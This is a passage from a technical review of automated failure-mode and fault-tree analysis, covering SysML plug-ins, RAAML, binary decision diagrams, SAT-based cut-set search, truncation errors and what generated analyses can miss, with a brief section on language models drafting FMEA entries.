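The plug-in follows these links from each failure mode to every system effect they lead to, and records the detections and mitigations along the way. Hecht and Baum wanted this detail because an ordinary FMEA row skips from the next-level effect to the end effect, so a reader can't tell where in between somebody would notice the failure or stop it.

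Their example is a water supply in which a computer controls a pump and a valve using pressure, flow and level readings. The plug-in found 1,110 paths where a conventional FMEA would have 37 rows, an average of 30 paths per row. Many of these paths share a starting point and differ only in their route, so a manual analysis would not necessarily miss 1,073 failures. According to *Use of SysML for the Creation of FMEAs* (2019), which also presents the plug-in, the output fills six worksheets. They include a summary for each failure mode and a matrix technicians can use to look up the likely causes of a symptom.

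Hecht and Baum also model an attacker as a component whose failure modes are attacks, so the plug-in traces a forged message the same way it traces a broken sensor. They found that malicious data escaped detection more often than any other failure mode and had the most severe effects.

The method is weaker on combinations. As Hecht and Baum describe it, a path links one failure mode to the next, with no AND gate for two that arrive together. The obstacle-braking system would have six paths, with the mitigation in square brackets:

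```
D -> no camera report                 -> [other sensor] -> no command -> no braking
U -> no ultrasonic report             -> [other sensor] -> no command -> no braking
P -> no power -> no camera report     -> [other sensor] -> no command -> no braking
P -> no power -> no ultrasonic report -> [other sensor] -> no command -> no braking
F -> no command -> no braking
B -> no braking
```

Both paths from P appear to have a mitigation, but P disables the other sensor as well. A reader has to compare the two lines to notice that P alone prevents braking, whereas HiP-HOPS finds this by reducing the formula. The pair would be easy to overlook among 1,110 paths.

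### Deriving dependencies from connections

Engineers using Hecht and Baum's method still have to write how failures pass between neighbouring parts. Wang, Russell and Niculita try to take more from the design itself in *An MBSE Driven Framework for Automated Generation of RAM Risk Models*, a 2026 prognostics conference paper on reliability, availability and maintainability (RAM). Their rules turn each part into an item, each connection into a dependency and each flow of energy or signals into a route for failures. They applied the rules to a remotely operated underwater vehicle with its control rack, power supply and cable. The results include a map of failure routes and a reliability block diagram, in which the system works as long as a path of working parts leads from one end to the other.

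Connections alone don't determine whether a component needs all its inputs or only one. Wang and colleagues infer redundancy from repeated parts, which become parallel branches in the block diagram. Applied literally, this rule would miss the redundancy in the obstacle-braking system, because the camera detector and the ultrasonic sensor are different parts. It would also treat two identical pumps as alternatives even if the system needed the flow from both. Somebody has to specify the fusion unit's AND condition in an annotation, a state machine or a correction to the generated diagram.

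Wang and colleagues report that the modelling took 34% fewer working hours for the simplest of three systems, 48% fewer for the underwater vehicle and 55% fewer for a system with incomplete design documents. These figures exclude the work of building the SysML model. The exclusion matters most for the third system, because someone had to make up for the missing documents before applying the rules. The failure rates also came from outside the model, and Wang and colleagues say the method still requires substantial manual effort from reliability engineers.

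### RAAML, a shared vocabulary

Each generator requires the engineer to mark up the model in a different way. Tech Briefs' *Automated Generation of Failure Modes and Effects Document* describes an early NASA plug-in that worked only if the model followed a specific template. Companies that exchange models therefore struggle to exchange the failure data in them. OMG's remedy is RAAML, the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language, which extends SysML with standard elements for FMEA, fault trees and other methods. Work on it began in 2016, and the group developing it included Ford, Rolls-Royce and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

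The design described by Biggs, Armonas and colleagues (2019) in *OMG standard for integrating safety and reliability analysis into MBSE* is based on the situation, meaning a system in some place, time and state, such as a fire in a ship's engine compartment. Causes, failure modes and effects are all kinds of situation, and causal links connect them. The same element can therefore be a failure mode in an FMEA and a basic event in a fault tree.

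OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) Libraries and Profiles* (2021) defines an FMEA item as one failure mode with at least one cause, at least one final effect and a risk priority number. A `RelevantTo` link connects the failure mode to a component in the design. The library has seven general failure modes, including loss of function, unintended function and delayed function. Separate links show a fault activating an error, one error leading to another, and an error ending in a failure.

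RAAML standardises how engineers record an analysis but doesn't prescribe an algorithm for deriving one. OMG calls the FMEA part "a simple tabular view", and its built-in formula only multiplies the three scores. According to Biggs and colleagues, any tool that fully supports SysML can do this without new software. But an item may have several causes and effects with different scores and only one risk priority number, so someone has to choose which scores to multiply. A program could compute effects by following the error links, but a vendor would have to write it.

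OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) 1.1 RTF*, the list of issues for a later revision, includes an issue titled "Lack of consideration of Cut Sets", which OMG closed without a change. A cut set is a combination of failures that together cause the system to fail. No Magic (2025) offers a RAAML-based plug-in that creates an FMEA table, a table of interfaces and a diagram of parameters. A plug-in can use RAAML's vocabulary without computing any failure effects, so a buyer can't infer from the term "RAAML-based" that this one computes them.

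### SysML v2 and the missing FMEA library

OMG announced the adoption of SysML v2 in July 2025 and published the formal standard that September. Engineers can write a v2 model as text, so a program can read lines such as `connect supply.powerOut to camera.powerIn;` without interpreting a drawing. OMG (2025) lists standard libraries for geometry, units, requirements and several other subjects. None is specifically for FMEA, and the closest to safety is one for cause and effect.

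RAAML doesn't yet fill the gap. OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026) lists version 1.1 (December 2025) as the current formal standard and version 1.2 (September 2026) as a beta. The beta adds an aerospace method, proposed in OMG's *Add Functional Hazard Assessment (FHA) method to RAAML* (2025), that classifies the severity of each function's failure. But RAAML was developed from SysML v1, and OMG still distributes the beta as profiles and libraries in the older format. In July 2025, Pepper and colleagues, who include a co-chair of the RAAML group, listed integrating RAAML with SysML v2 as future work.

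Other safety and security libraries for v2 have appeared sooner:

- Ahlbrecht, Durak and Wagner (2025), in *Open-Source SysML v2 Library for the System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, cover a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe control actions.
- Galois, a US research company, and its partners have released a library that brings AADL, the language behind EMV2, into SysML v2.
- OMG's *System Profile for Effective Cyber Threat-based Risk Assessments (SPECTRA)* (2025), a beta, has a volume for v2.

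The delay matters in practice because large customers are preparing to switch to SysML version 2. In February, the US defence department issued the Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture's *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* (2026). A project that switches before RAAML is updated will have to define its own FMEA elements, the duplication that RAAML was meant to end.

### Language models that propose the entries

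A language model can propose failure modes itself, whereas copying and computing both start from failure modes that people supplied. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave architecture diagrams of several car systems to general-purpose language models. The models extracted the components and signals, sorted the components into categories and filled in an FMEA sheet, including the scores for severity, occurrence and detection. The prompts restricted the models to the system in the diagram to reduce invented content, and a human expert checked the output.

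Compared with answers validated by experts, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70% to 90% accurate on the three scores. Neither figure measures whether the models proposed a complete set of failure modes or identified their effects correctly, which are the two hardest parts of an FMEA.

Small error rates also accumulate. The obstacle-braking system has five connections. If a model reads each one correctly with a probability of 0.92, and its errors are independent, the chance of reading all five correctly is $0.92^5 \approx 0.66$. Suppose the model overlooks the line from the power supply to the ultrasonic sensor. The loss of both reports then appears to require

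$$(D \lor P) \land U = (D \land U) \lor (P \land U),$$

and P is no longer a single point of failure. One missing line would hide the most useful finding of the whole analysis. The scores accumulate errors too. If each score is right 70% to 90% of the time, again independently, all three are right in only 34% to 73% of rows.

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy found that poorly drawn diagrams markedly reduced accuracy. An engineer with a machine-readable model can avoid this problem, because an ordinary program can read the model's connections exactly. The language model would then only have to propose failure modes and annotations for an engineer to approve, and a tool such as HiP-HOPS could compute the effects.

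The models were also unreliable at devising new ways to detect a failure. This weakness is serious because a fault that stays hidden until an inspection is far more likely to be present than one the vehicle reports at once, as the earlier calculation for an ultrasonic sensor showed.

*JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models use an existing fault tree. It contains 126 fault trees written as structured text, averaging 140 nodes each, and 3,130 test conversations built from them. In each conversation, a model questions a simulated user to find out which faults have occurred. The user answers vaguely and later corrects an earlier statement. The model passes only if it identifies every fault within a limited number of turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 53.76%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 led the open models with 41.40%.

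These scores are weak evidence of how well models can draft an FMEA, since most failures came from poor planning of the conversation. They probably also understate what current models can do, because the paper mentions a newer Gemini model. How the researchers made the trees is more relevant. Experts drew three by hand, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the other 123 from those examples. Experts then reviewed the drafts, so the finished trees reflect the reviewers' work as well as the models'.

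Language models probably help most with familiar parts, whose failure modes are documented in manuals and old FMEA tables. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, note that identifying failure modes becomes speculative for new technology with no history of failures. A language model also has little to draw on in such cases, although its entries may read just as fluently. Younus and colleagues also warn that AI methods often lack transparency. An engineer who doubts a computed effect can follow the fault tree down to the annotation that produced it, but to check an effect drafted by a language model, the engineer has to work out the propagation independently, so the draft doesn't save that work.

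## How tools find combinations without trying them all

Even a program that works out the effects of single failures quickly cannot do the same for every combination. A system with 1,000 failure modes has

$$\binom{1000}{2} = 499{,}500 \text{ pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{1000}{3} = 166{,}167{,}000 \text{ triples},$$

and about 41 billion combinations of four. AutoSteve, the circuit simulator from the 1990s, ran 214 failures in about a minute. At that speed the pairs would take 39 hours, the triples a year and a half, and the combinations of four nearly 370 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish the triples in 13 hours but would still need more than four months for the combinations of four. There are about 200 times as many combinations of five.

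Testing every combination would be mostly redundant. The five failure modes of the obstacle-braking system form 31 combinations, and 29 of them prevent braking. The four minimal cut sets {B}, {F}, {P} and {D, U} account for all 29, because any combination that contains one of them also prevents braking. This holds only if an extra failure never cancels the effect of another. Engineers call such a system coherent, and any formula built only from AND and OR describes a coherent system.

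### Where backward search saves work and where it does not

A program that searches backward from the top event combines two failures only where an AND gate joins them. There it pairs each cut set of one input with each cut set of the other, whereas at an OR gate it just lists the cut sets of all the inputs. Suppose that, of 1,000 failure modes, 900 are unrelated to the top event, 80 cause it alone, and the other 20 are split evenly between two redundant channels. The search never reaches the 900. It lists 80 single failures and 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, and never considers the other 499,400 pairs. Walker and colleagues say this is why HiP-HOPS avoids "much of the combinatorial explosion" of forward analysis.

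It can't avoid all of it. Take a system with three redundant channels, each with 20 failure modes that disable it:

$$T = (a_1 \lor \dots \lor a_{20}) \land (b_1 \lor \dots \lor b_{20}) \land (c_1 \lor \dots \lor c_{20})$$

The formula has only 60 variables, 20 for each channel, but it has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 minimal cut sets, because any failure from the first channel forms one with any from the second and any from the third. Adding redundant channels makes the system safer but multiplies the number of cut sets by 20 each time, to 160,000 with a fourth channel and 3.2 million with a fifth.

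A better search can't shorten this list, because all 8,000 sets are correct answers. The FMEA table would have 24,000 entries, three for each set. The same kind of growth affected the wheel brake analyses that ran out of time or memory. However, a program that only calculates the probability of the top event doesn't have to list the sets.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a formula as a series of yes-or-no questions about basic events. Each question leads to another question or to a final answer. The diagram rests on a simple identity, in which $f_{E=1}$ is the formula $f$ with event $E$ assumed to have occurred and $f_{E=0}$ is the formula with $E$ assumed not to have occurred:

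$$f = (E \land f_{E=1}) \lor (\lnot E \land f_{E=0})$$

The two halves can't both be true, so their probabilities simply add up:

$$P(f) = p_E \, P(f_{E=1}) + (1 - p_E)\, P(f_{E=0})$$

The diagram for missing braking has five nodes when the events are in the order B, F, P, D, U. The last column uses the same invented probabilities as before (0.001 each for B, F and P, and 0.01 each for D and U). The calculation runs from the bottom row up.

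| Node | If it has occurred | If it has not | Probability of no braking from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | No braking | Go to F | 0.0030967 |
| F | No braking | Go to P | 0.0020988 |
| P | No braking | Go to D | 0.0010999 |
| D | Go to U | Braking works | 0.0001 |
| U | No braking | Braking works | 0.01 |

The figure in the top row is exact. The program does one short calculation per node, however many cut sets the diagram represents. The three redundant channels need 60 nodes, one for each failure mode. If any failure in the first channel has occurred, the path continues to the second channel. Otherwise, the system works. The diagram contains all 8,000 cut sets as paths, but the program never has to write them out.

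No route asks about the same event twice, so a shared event, such as the boiler's pressure transmitter, can't distort the total.

The program builds the diagram directly from the fault tree, starting with the basic events and joining the diagrams of smaller branches at each gate. If an engineer also wants the cut sets, the program can extract them from the routes that end in failure. Some routes contain unnecessary events. For example, if the diagram tested D before P, one route would give {D, P}, although P alone is enough to cause the failure. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes an extra step for coherent trees that removes such sets.

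The order of the questions can greatly affect the size of the diagram. For example, a system might have ten functions, each with a main unit and a backup, and fail if any function loses both. If the question about each main unit is followed immediately by the one about its backup, the diagram has 20 nodes. If the questions about all ten main units come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for every possible set of failed main units before the first question about a backup, which brings it to 2,046 nodes. With 20 functions, the two orders give 40 and 2,097,150 nodes. Programs choose the order by rules of thumb, and finding the best order is still a research problem.

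Basgöze and colleagues compared three programs on 215 fault trees with between 22 and 1,567 basic events, limiting each run to five minutes. The trees for fire sprinklers, railway stations and a canal lock took less than a second each. The largest diagrams had more than a million nodes, and some from the researchers' own program, Storm, were over ten times as large as those from a rival, SCRAM, mainly because of the order of events. All three programs computed the probability much faster than they listed the cut sets. Most of the trees were randomly generated, so the times are only a rough guide to industrial models, but computing the probability should be much faster than listing the cut sets for those models too.

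*Fast-MCS* (2026) uses similar splitting to find the cut sets of networks. It starts with the minimal paths between two points and repeatedly divides them into those that contain a chosen element and those that don't. This avoids expanding long formulas, which would take a lot of time and memory in large networks.

### Searching with a satisfiability solver

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, is a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. If there are none, it proves that. To find cut sets, an analysis tool asks the solver a series of questions:

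1. Can the top event occur with at most one failure?
2. If so, record that failure, add a rule that excludes every combination containing it, and ask again.
3. When the answer is no, raise the limit to two failures, then three, and so on.
4. Stop when the top event can't occur under the rules collected so far, however many failures the solver allows.

For the obstacle-braking system, the first round finds {B}, {F} and {P}, and the second finds {D, U}. With those four sets excluded, no remaining combination prevents braking. The solver proves this without testing them one by one, so the list is complete.

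In a coherent fault tree, assuming that everything has failed is enough to cause the top event, so the difficulty is in finding small combinations. Limiting the number of failures ensures that the combinations found are small, because any smaller cut set would have turned up in an earlier round, when the limit was lower.

The method is particularly useful for models with states. In *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues report that earlier methods based on decision diagrams are typically unusable for behavioural models of realistic size. They adapted IC3, a model-checking algorithm that relies on a SAT solver. One change, which took only about 20 lines of code, makes the solver first assume that nothing has failed and switch a fault on only when it has to.

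IC3 normally examines short sequences of events before long ones, which can waste effort. Suppose a leaking tank takes ten steps to run dry, but only three if its drain valve is also stuck open. The search would first find the leak and the stuck valve together, and only later find that the leak alone is enough to empty the tank. Bozzano and colleagues therefore search by the number of faults instead of the length of the sequence. Each round also reuses what the previous one proved.

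In *Efficient SMT-Based Analysis of Failure Propagation*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2021) extend this kind of search to components that can be partly degraded as well as failed. They use an SMT solver, which can also reason about things such as numbers. Their method was much faster than other systems wherever they could compare them.

A solver can also find the most probable minimal cut set without listing the others. Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, do this with MaxSAT, in which the solver minimises a total penalty. Each failure's penalty is the negative logarithm of its probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. With the invented figures above and logarithms to base 10, B, F and P have a penalty of 3 each, while {D, U} has 2 + 2 = 4, so the solver would return one of the three single failures. This is a good way to decide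 what to fix first, but it doesn't give the total risk, which may come from thousands of improbable sets.

### The worst case

No known method is fast for every fault tree. To see why, suppose that each of $n$ basic events has a probability of one half. All $2^n$ combinations are then equally likely, and

$$P(T) = \frac{\text{number of combinations that cause } T}{2^n}.$$

For the obstacle-braking system this is 29/32. A program that computes exact probabilities can therefore count the combinations that make a formula true. In 1979 Leslie Valiant proved that such counting is among the hardest problems in a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Computer scientists strongly believe that no algorithm can solve these problems in time that grows only moderately with the size of the formula. Rauzy (2018) explains in *Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment*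 that the result holds even for coherent formulas.

Decision diagrams are also subject to this limit. The calculation on a finished diagram is fast, but building the diagram can take too much time and memory. According to Rauzy, diagrams for models with several hundred basic events or more may not fit into a computer's memory. Calculating the exact probability from many cut sets is also impractical. The standard formula adds the probability of every set, subtracts that of every pair of sets, adds that of every triple and so on. For $n$ cut sets it has $2^n - 1$ terms, so for 8,000 sets the number of terms has more than 2,400 digits.

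Models with states are even harder to solve, and Rauzy says this is why industry mostly keeps to fault trees and similar formulas despite their limitations. An engineer who chooses a fault tree because a program can solve it may leave out repairs, standby behaviour or the order of events.

Safety models are easier than the worst case because they are coherent, or nearly so, and most of their events are improbable. If no event has a probability above $p$, a set of $k + 1$ independent events has a probability of at most $p^{k+1}$. A program that ignores sets whose probability is below a suitable cut-off therefore has to consider only sets of up to $k$ events, and the number of these sets grows far more slowly than $2^n$.

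### What a cut-off can hide

Ignoring sets above a chosen order or below a chosen probability is called truncation. Suppose that each of the 60 failure modes in the three-channel system has a probability of $10^{-4}$. Every cut set then has a probability of $10^{-12}$. With a cut-off of $10^{-11}$, the program discards all 8,000 and reports that the risk is zero. But together they contribute about

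$$8{,}000 \times 10^{-12} = 8 \times 10^{-9},$$

which is eight times as high as a target of $10^{-9}$.

An analyst would probably be suspicious of a total of zero. But suppose the system also has a single failure with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The total is then $5 \times 10^{-10}$ with a cut-off of either $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-11}$, so it seems to have settled at half the target. With a cut-off of $10^{-13}$, it jumps to $8.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

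A more detailed model can make the error worse. If an engineer models each channel as a single event with a probability of about 0.002, the only cut set has a probability of $0.002^3 = 8 \times 10^{-9}$, well above the cut-off of $10^{-11}$. If the engineer splits each channel into its 20 failure modes, the same risk is divided among 8,000 cut sets that all fall below the cut-off and are discarded. Rauzy calls this the model refinement paradox: "The more refined is the model, the lower is the risk estimation." The paradox is particularly relevant to automatic generation, which makes large, detailed fault trees easy to produce.

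The best reply is to compute the total without a cut-off. The 60-node decision diagram gives

$$\left(1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{20}\right)^3 \approx 7.98 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Many programs also look for modules, which are parts of the tree that share no events with the rest. They can calculate each module separately and replace it with a single event. Each channel here is a module, so such a program could reverse the engineer's split and get the right answer. If the channels share some events, they are no longer separate modules, so the example is harder, although a decision diagram may still be small enough to build.

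If a complete calculation is impossible, the program can at least put an upper limit on the total probability of the sets it discarded. A crude limit for the example is 8,000 sets times the cut-off of $10^{-11}$, or $8 \times 10^{-8}$. That is ten times the true figure, but the analyst can see from it that the result doesn't demonstrate compliance with the target. Rauzy notes that both cut-set programs and decision-diagram programs can track such a limit.

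Similar limits exist for truncation by order. *Évaluation probabiliste approchée des grands arbres de défaillance* (Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues, 1992) proposed an early one. The SAT-based search of Bozzano and colleagues gives lower and upper bounds on the probability at any point, and these get closer as the search continues. Suppose such a search has covered all pairs in the three-channel system and found no cut sets. Any cut set must then contain at least three failures. The probability that three or more of the 60 occur is about $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$, so the risk lies between zero and that figure.

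These methods answer the objection only when engineers use them. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy observed that almost all tools for one common type of risk model relied on minimal cut sets and added up their probabilities. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) still contrasts FaultTree+, which simplifies formulas by Boolean rules, with the ITEM Toolkit and Astra-3, which use decision diagrams, and warns that results can differ between tools. For one wheel brake requirement, Stewart and colleagues used the target itself, $10^{-9}$, as the cut-off, which removed more than 900,000 combinations of three or four faults. This didn't change the conclusion, because any one of the remaining combinations was enough to exceed the target. In a better design, the discarded combinations might have determined whether the target was met.

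A truncated list can also mislead an engineer who reuses it for another question. Suppose the first of the three channels is switched off for maintenance. The risk is now losing the other two, which has a probability of about $0.002^2 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. But the list made with a cut-off of $10^{-11}$ is empty, and it stays empty when the engineer assumes that a channel has failed. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from a US research institute for the electricity industry, advises analysts that they may need to recalculate the whole model when they treat an event as certain.

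### Cut-offs in three nuclear models

Rauzy tested the effect of cut-offs on parts of the risk models of three nuclear power plants, one American and two European. The models have 1,733, 2,312 and 2,816 basic events. The calculations ran on an ordinary PC with 8 GB of memory, using XFTA, a program Rauzy develops. Each cell gives the number of minimal cut sets and their share of the total found with the lowest cut-off:

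| Cut-off | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 122 (89.95%) | 4 (11.41%) | 3 (18.51%) |
| $10^{-9}$ | 6,120 (97.63%) | 590 (59.96%) | 457 (78.07%) |
| $10^{-12}$ | 480,930 (99.89%) | 146,831 (95.54%) | 36,717 (99.12%) |
| $10^{-15}$ | 17,579,596 (100%) | 11,459,524 (100%) | 958,104 (99.98%) |

Cut-offs work much better on these models than on the three-channel example. In the first model, three cut sets account for almost 75% of the risk. The totals level off as the cut-off falls, and each calculation in the table took at most five minutes. But a cut-off of $10^{-9}$ would miss 40% of the risk in the second model.

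The percentages don't account for anything below the lowest cut-off, because the result there is defined as 100%. Even at that cut-off, between 13% and 23% of the basic events appeared in none of the cut sets, so an engineer may have spent days modelling a part that has no influence on the result. Rauzy also warns that rankings of the most important components can vary erratically with the cut-off, even when the total barely changes.

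Uncertainty about the failure data had a much larger effect than a low cut-off. When Rauzy doubled the probability of every basic event, the total rose by a factor of about 10 in the first model, 26 in the second and 17 in the third. Doubling each probability multiplies the probability of a three-event cut set by eight, and that of a larger set by more. A calculation without truncation can therefore still give an inaccurate risk figure. But errors in the data may raise or lower the figure, whereas discarding cut sets can only reduce their sum.

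### Choosing what an engineer should read

To know what to change, an engineer has to look at individual combinations rather than just a total, and there may be far too many of them. At one minute each, reading the 8,000 triples of the three-channel system would take 133 hours.

Price and Taylor (2002), in *Automated multiple failure FMEA*, argue that even if a program could produce the complete report on multiple failures, engineers could not practically "read, understand and act on all of the results". Their method, which extends AutoSteve, uses approximate failure rates to select the most likely combinations, simulates only those, and reports only the ones that reveal something new.

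In an earlier account, Price describes the car lighting circuit, whose 214 single failures could in theory form about $2.6 \times 10^{64}$ combinations. The program multiplies the estimated likelihoods of the failures in a combination and keeps it only if the product is above a limit, normally one in a billion. It also drops impossible combinations, such as a wire that is both disconnected and shorted to ground. That left 6,735 combinations, including the single failures, and simulating them took about an hour and a half.

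The program then compares each combination with its parts. Let $D_X$ be the set of differences that failure $X$ makes to the system's functions, meaning functions that are missing when they should be present or present when they should not be. The program leaves a pair out of the report if

$$D_{XY} = D_X \quad\text{or}\quad D_{XY} = D_Y \quad\text{or}\quad D_{XY} = D_X \cup D_Y.$$

In the obstacle-braking system, D and U make no difference separately but prevent braking together, so the program would keep that pair. P prevents braking with or without D, so the program would drop the pair of D and P. For the lighting circuit, 342 entries remained, made up of the 214 single failures and 128 combinations. Only about 2% of the simulated combinations needed an engineer's attention, and at one minute per entry, the whole report would take less than six hours to review.

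Price and Taylor later applied the method to a range of electrical subsystems and concluded that it works well for realistically complex systems. The reduction is impressive and leaves a list short enough to read, but some of what was left out may have been important.

Price gives an example of a pair of failures that the test rejects: one disables the main beam and the other disables the dipped beam. Under the formula, the pair has no new effect, but a driver at night loses all the headlights instead of half of them. If an engineer defines another function, "at least one beam works", its loss counts as a new difference and the pair appears in the report. The FMEA table from HiP-HOPS has the same weakness and a similar remedy.

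The likelihood limit is also a form of truncation. Every triple in the three-channel example has a probability of one in a trillion, well below the limit of one in a billion, so the program would simulate none of them. Omitting them matters less here than in a risk calculation, because the purpose is to discover unexpected effects rather than add up probabilities. Price argues that many combinations of four or more failures are too improbable to matter in practice.

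One failure that directly causes another is less of a problem, because the simulator treats the case as a single failure. If a short circuit blows a fuse, for example, the simulator works out both effects from the short circuit alone. But it simulates one subsystem at a time, and Price acknowledges that some of the worst design problems come from interactions between subsystems.

The selection also depends heavily on rough estimates. If an engineer estimates the likelihood of two failures at one in 10,000 each, the pair has a likelihood of one in 100 million and the program simulates it. If the engineer estimates that each is ten times less likely, the pair's likelihood falls to one in 10 billion. The program then skips the pair, so the analysis doesn't show the combined effect of the two failures.

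## What a generated analysis can leave out

The argument that automation masters multiple failures has five premises:

1. The model contains every relevant failure mode and every path along which a failure can spread.
2. The program finds every minimal combination of the failures in the model.
3. The program discards only combinations that are negligible, even when added together.
4. Engineers have named every harmful effect as a top event.
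5. People can check the result and use it.

If all five premises are true, engineers get every combination that matters, in a form they can act on. The search methods in the previous section satisfy the second premise whenever the computation finishes, and an upper limit on the discarded probability satisfies the third. But even a complete search covers only the model and the top events that people gave the program, and someone still has to judge the output.

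### Missing failure modes and paths

Suppose the designers' diagram of the obstacle-braking system shows only signals, namely the two sensor reports and the brake command. It has no power supply, and the sensors have no power inputs. A safety engineer who annotates this diagram writes:

```
Camera detector:    Omission-camera     = D
Ultrasonic sensor:  Omission-ultrasonic = U
```

The lines for the fusion unit and the brake stay the same. With the same invented probabilities as before (0.001 each for B, F and P, and 0.01 each for D and U), the results are:

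| | Power modelled | Power left out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | {B}, {F}, {P}, {D, U} | {B}, {F}, {D, U} |
| Fewest failures that silence both sensors | One | Two |
| Probability of losing both reports | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of no braking | 0.0031 | 0.0021 |

{P} is now missing, and the program gives no warning because every deviation in the model has a match at the other end of its connection. An engineer could repeat the analysis without any cut-off and still not find P.

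A mistake would be easier to catch if it left the sensors with unconnected power inputs, because the program could then report `Omission-power` as an unmatched deviation.

A missing failure mode is just as hard to notice. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reviews aircraft accidents and incidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In one case, from 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight controls false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft pitched down abruptly, and 12 people were seriously injured. An annotation with a single entry for "wrong value" doesn't distinguish a brief spike from a steady error, even though a check that stops one may let the other through.

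Wilkinson and colleagues say that components in accidents of this kind typically react to a bad input as designed. They take this as a sign of incomplete requirements or a cause nobody considered. Either problem can carry over into the annotations. An engineer finds deviations by comparing what a component does with what it should do, so if the requirement is incomplete, the engineer may see no deviation to record.

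A model can include every component and still lack a path between two of them. The tank in Lisagor's thesis has an alarm that should sound after any failure that threatens safety. An engineer could define the top event "the tank runs empty without an alarm" as a low level together with a silent alarm. A valve that sticks closed is enough to cause this event, but the analysis would not list it as a sufficient cause. The model has no path from the valve to the alarm because the two are not physically connected. Lisagor notes that an engineer could draw a path anyway, but its meaning would be unclear.

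### Failures with a shared cause

Redundancy works best when the redundant parts fail independently. A common-cause failure disables several of them at once, and the program finds it only if someone has modelled the cause. For the splash of mud that covers both obstacle sensors, the engineer has to add an event M to both sensor lines:

$$(D \lor P \lor M) \land (U \lor P \lor M) = P \lor M \lor (D \land U)$$

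{M} is now a minimal cut set. Without M, the program would treat the two sensor failures as independent and multiply their probabilities.

Engineers can also allow for shared causes they cannot name. The beta-factor method assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that disable its partner too. If each component fails with probability $p$, the probability of losing both is roughly

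$$\beta p + (1 - \beta)^2 p^2.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this gives 0.00059, about six times the 0.0001 for independent failures. The correction makes the risk figure more realistic, but the designers can't learn from it that mud is the problem. The engineer also has to choose $\beta$ and decide which components to pair.

A generated analysis can miss failures that arise because software processes share a computer. Lisagor modelled an airliner's wheel brakes, in which one software process issues the braking command and another monitors it. In the first analysis, a stuck command process led to unintended braking only in combination with other failures, such as a stuck monitor. Lisagor then added a model of the aircraft's shared computers and specified which software ran on which computer. The new analysis showed that a partial failure of one processor board leaves both processes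 stuck at the same time. The first results did not include this single point of failure, although the brake model was detailed.

Dependencies can also run from the software to the computer and back. A stuck process may use up the processor time that another process needs. Lisagor warns that traditional common-cause analysis may overlook this case, because the cause and effect are both in the brake software but the link between them is in the computer. The tank could have a similar problem if both level sensors plug into the same input card, since a short circuit in one may damage the card and disable the other.

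Civil aviation guidance requires common-cause analysis at every level of the design, alongside the main safety assessment. Lisagor describes three parts:

- Common mode analysis looks for dependencies that arise from design and maintenance.
- Zonal safety analysis looks at equipment installed close together.
- Particular risk analysis examines known threats, such as lightning, leaking hydraulic fluid or a burst tyre.

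Programs can help find shared causes of failure that no signal diagram contains. The European ISAAC project used three-dimensional models of an aircraft to find the equipment in the path of fragments from a burst engine disc or tyre. It modelled each path as one event that destroyed everything along it. However, the project treated every burst as spontaneous. Lisagor points out that certain brake failures make tyre bursts more likely, so bursts on different wheels may not be independent.

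Some of this information may never enter the design model. *Binding Fault Logic to System Design*, by Clegg, Stamp and McDermid, describes a SysML failure model for Rolls-Royce engine controllers. The model covers failures of the functions the designers specified, which make up the vast majority of the failure logic. It leaves out common-cause analysis, zonal analysis, fuel leaks and lightning strikes. Clegg and colleagues say engineers could add these later, but expect the savings to be less obvious. An engineer who took the model's output for the whole safety analysis would miss the causes that defeat redundancy.

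### Effects that nobody listed

HiP-HOPS derives its FMEA table from fault trees, so the table contains only effects that someone chose as top events. In the obstacle-braking example, the only top event was failure to brake. A false camera report could also make the vehicle brake on an empty road, but the table would not list that effect, even if the annotations contained every `Commission` line needed to derive it.

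In aviation, the list of top events comes from a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers identify how each of the system's functions could fail and classify the consequences. Analysts can easily guard against omissions from this list by also making every class of deviation at every system output a top event. With the six general classes, the brake's single output would give six top events, including braking that is too early or too strong. The extra computation is worthwhile if it finds an effect that the hazard assessment overlooked.

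Forward analysis depends less on a list of harmful effects. A simulator like AutoSteve reports every difference from the healthy system, so it would report braking on an empty road if an engineer had labelled braking as a function. In the e-bike study, simulation showed the bicycle braking by itself, which the engineer had not predicted.

With OCAS, the AltaRica tool, an analyst can also switch on several failures by hand and watch their effects spread through a diagram. Lisagor demonstrates this with four failures that together cause a loss of wheel braking. But an effect that involves several outputs may require an observer, an extra component that combines them, and someone has to know which combination to observe.

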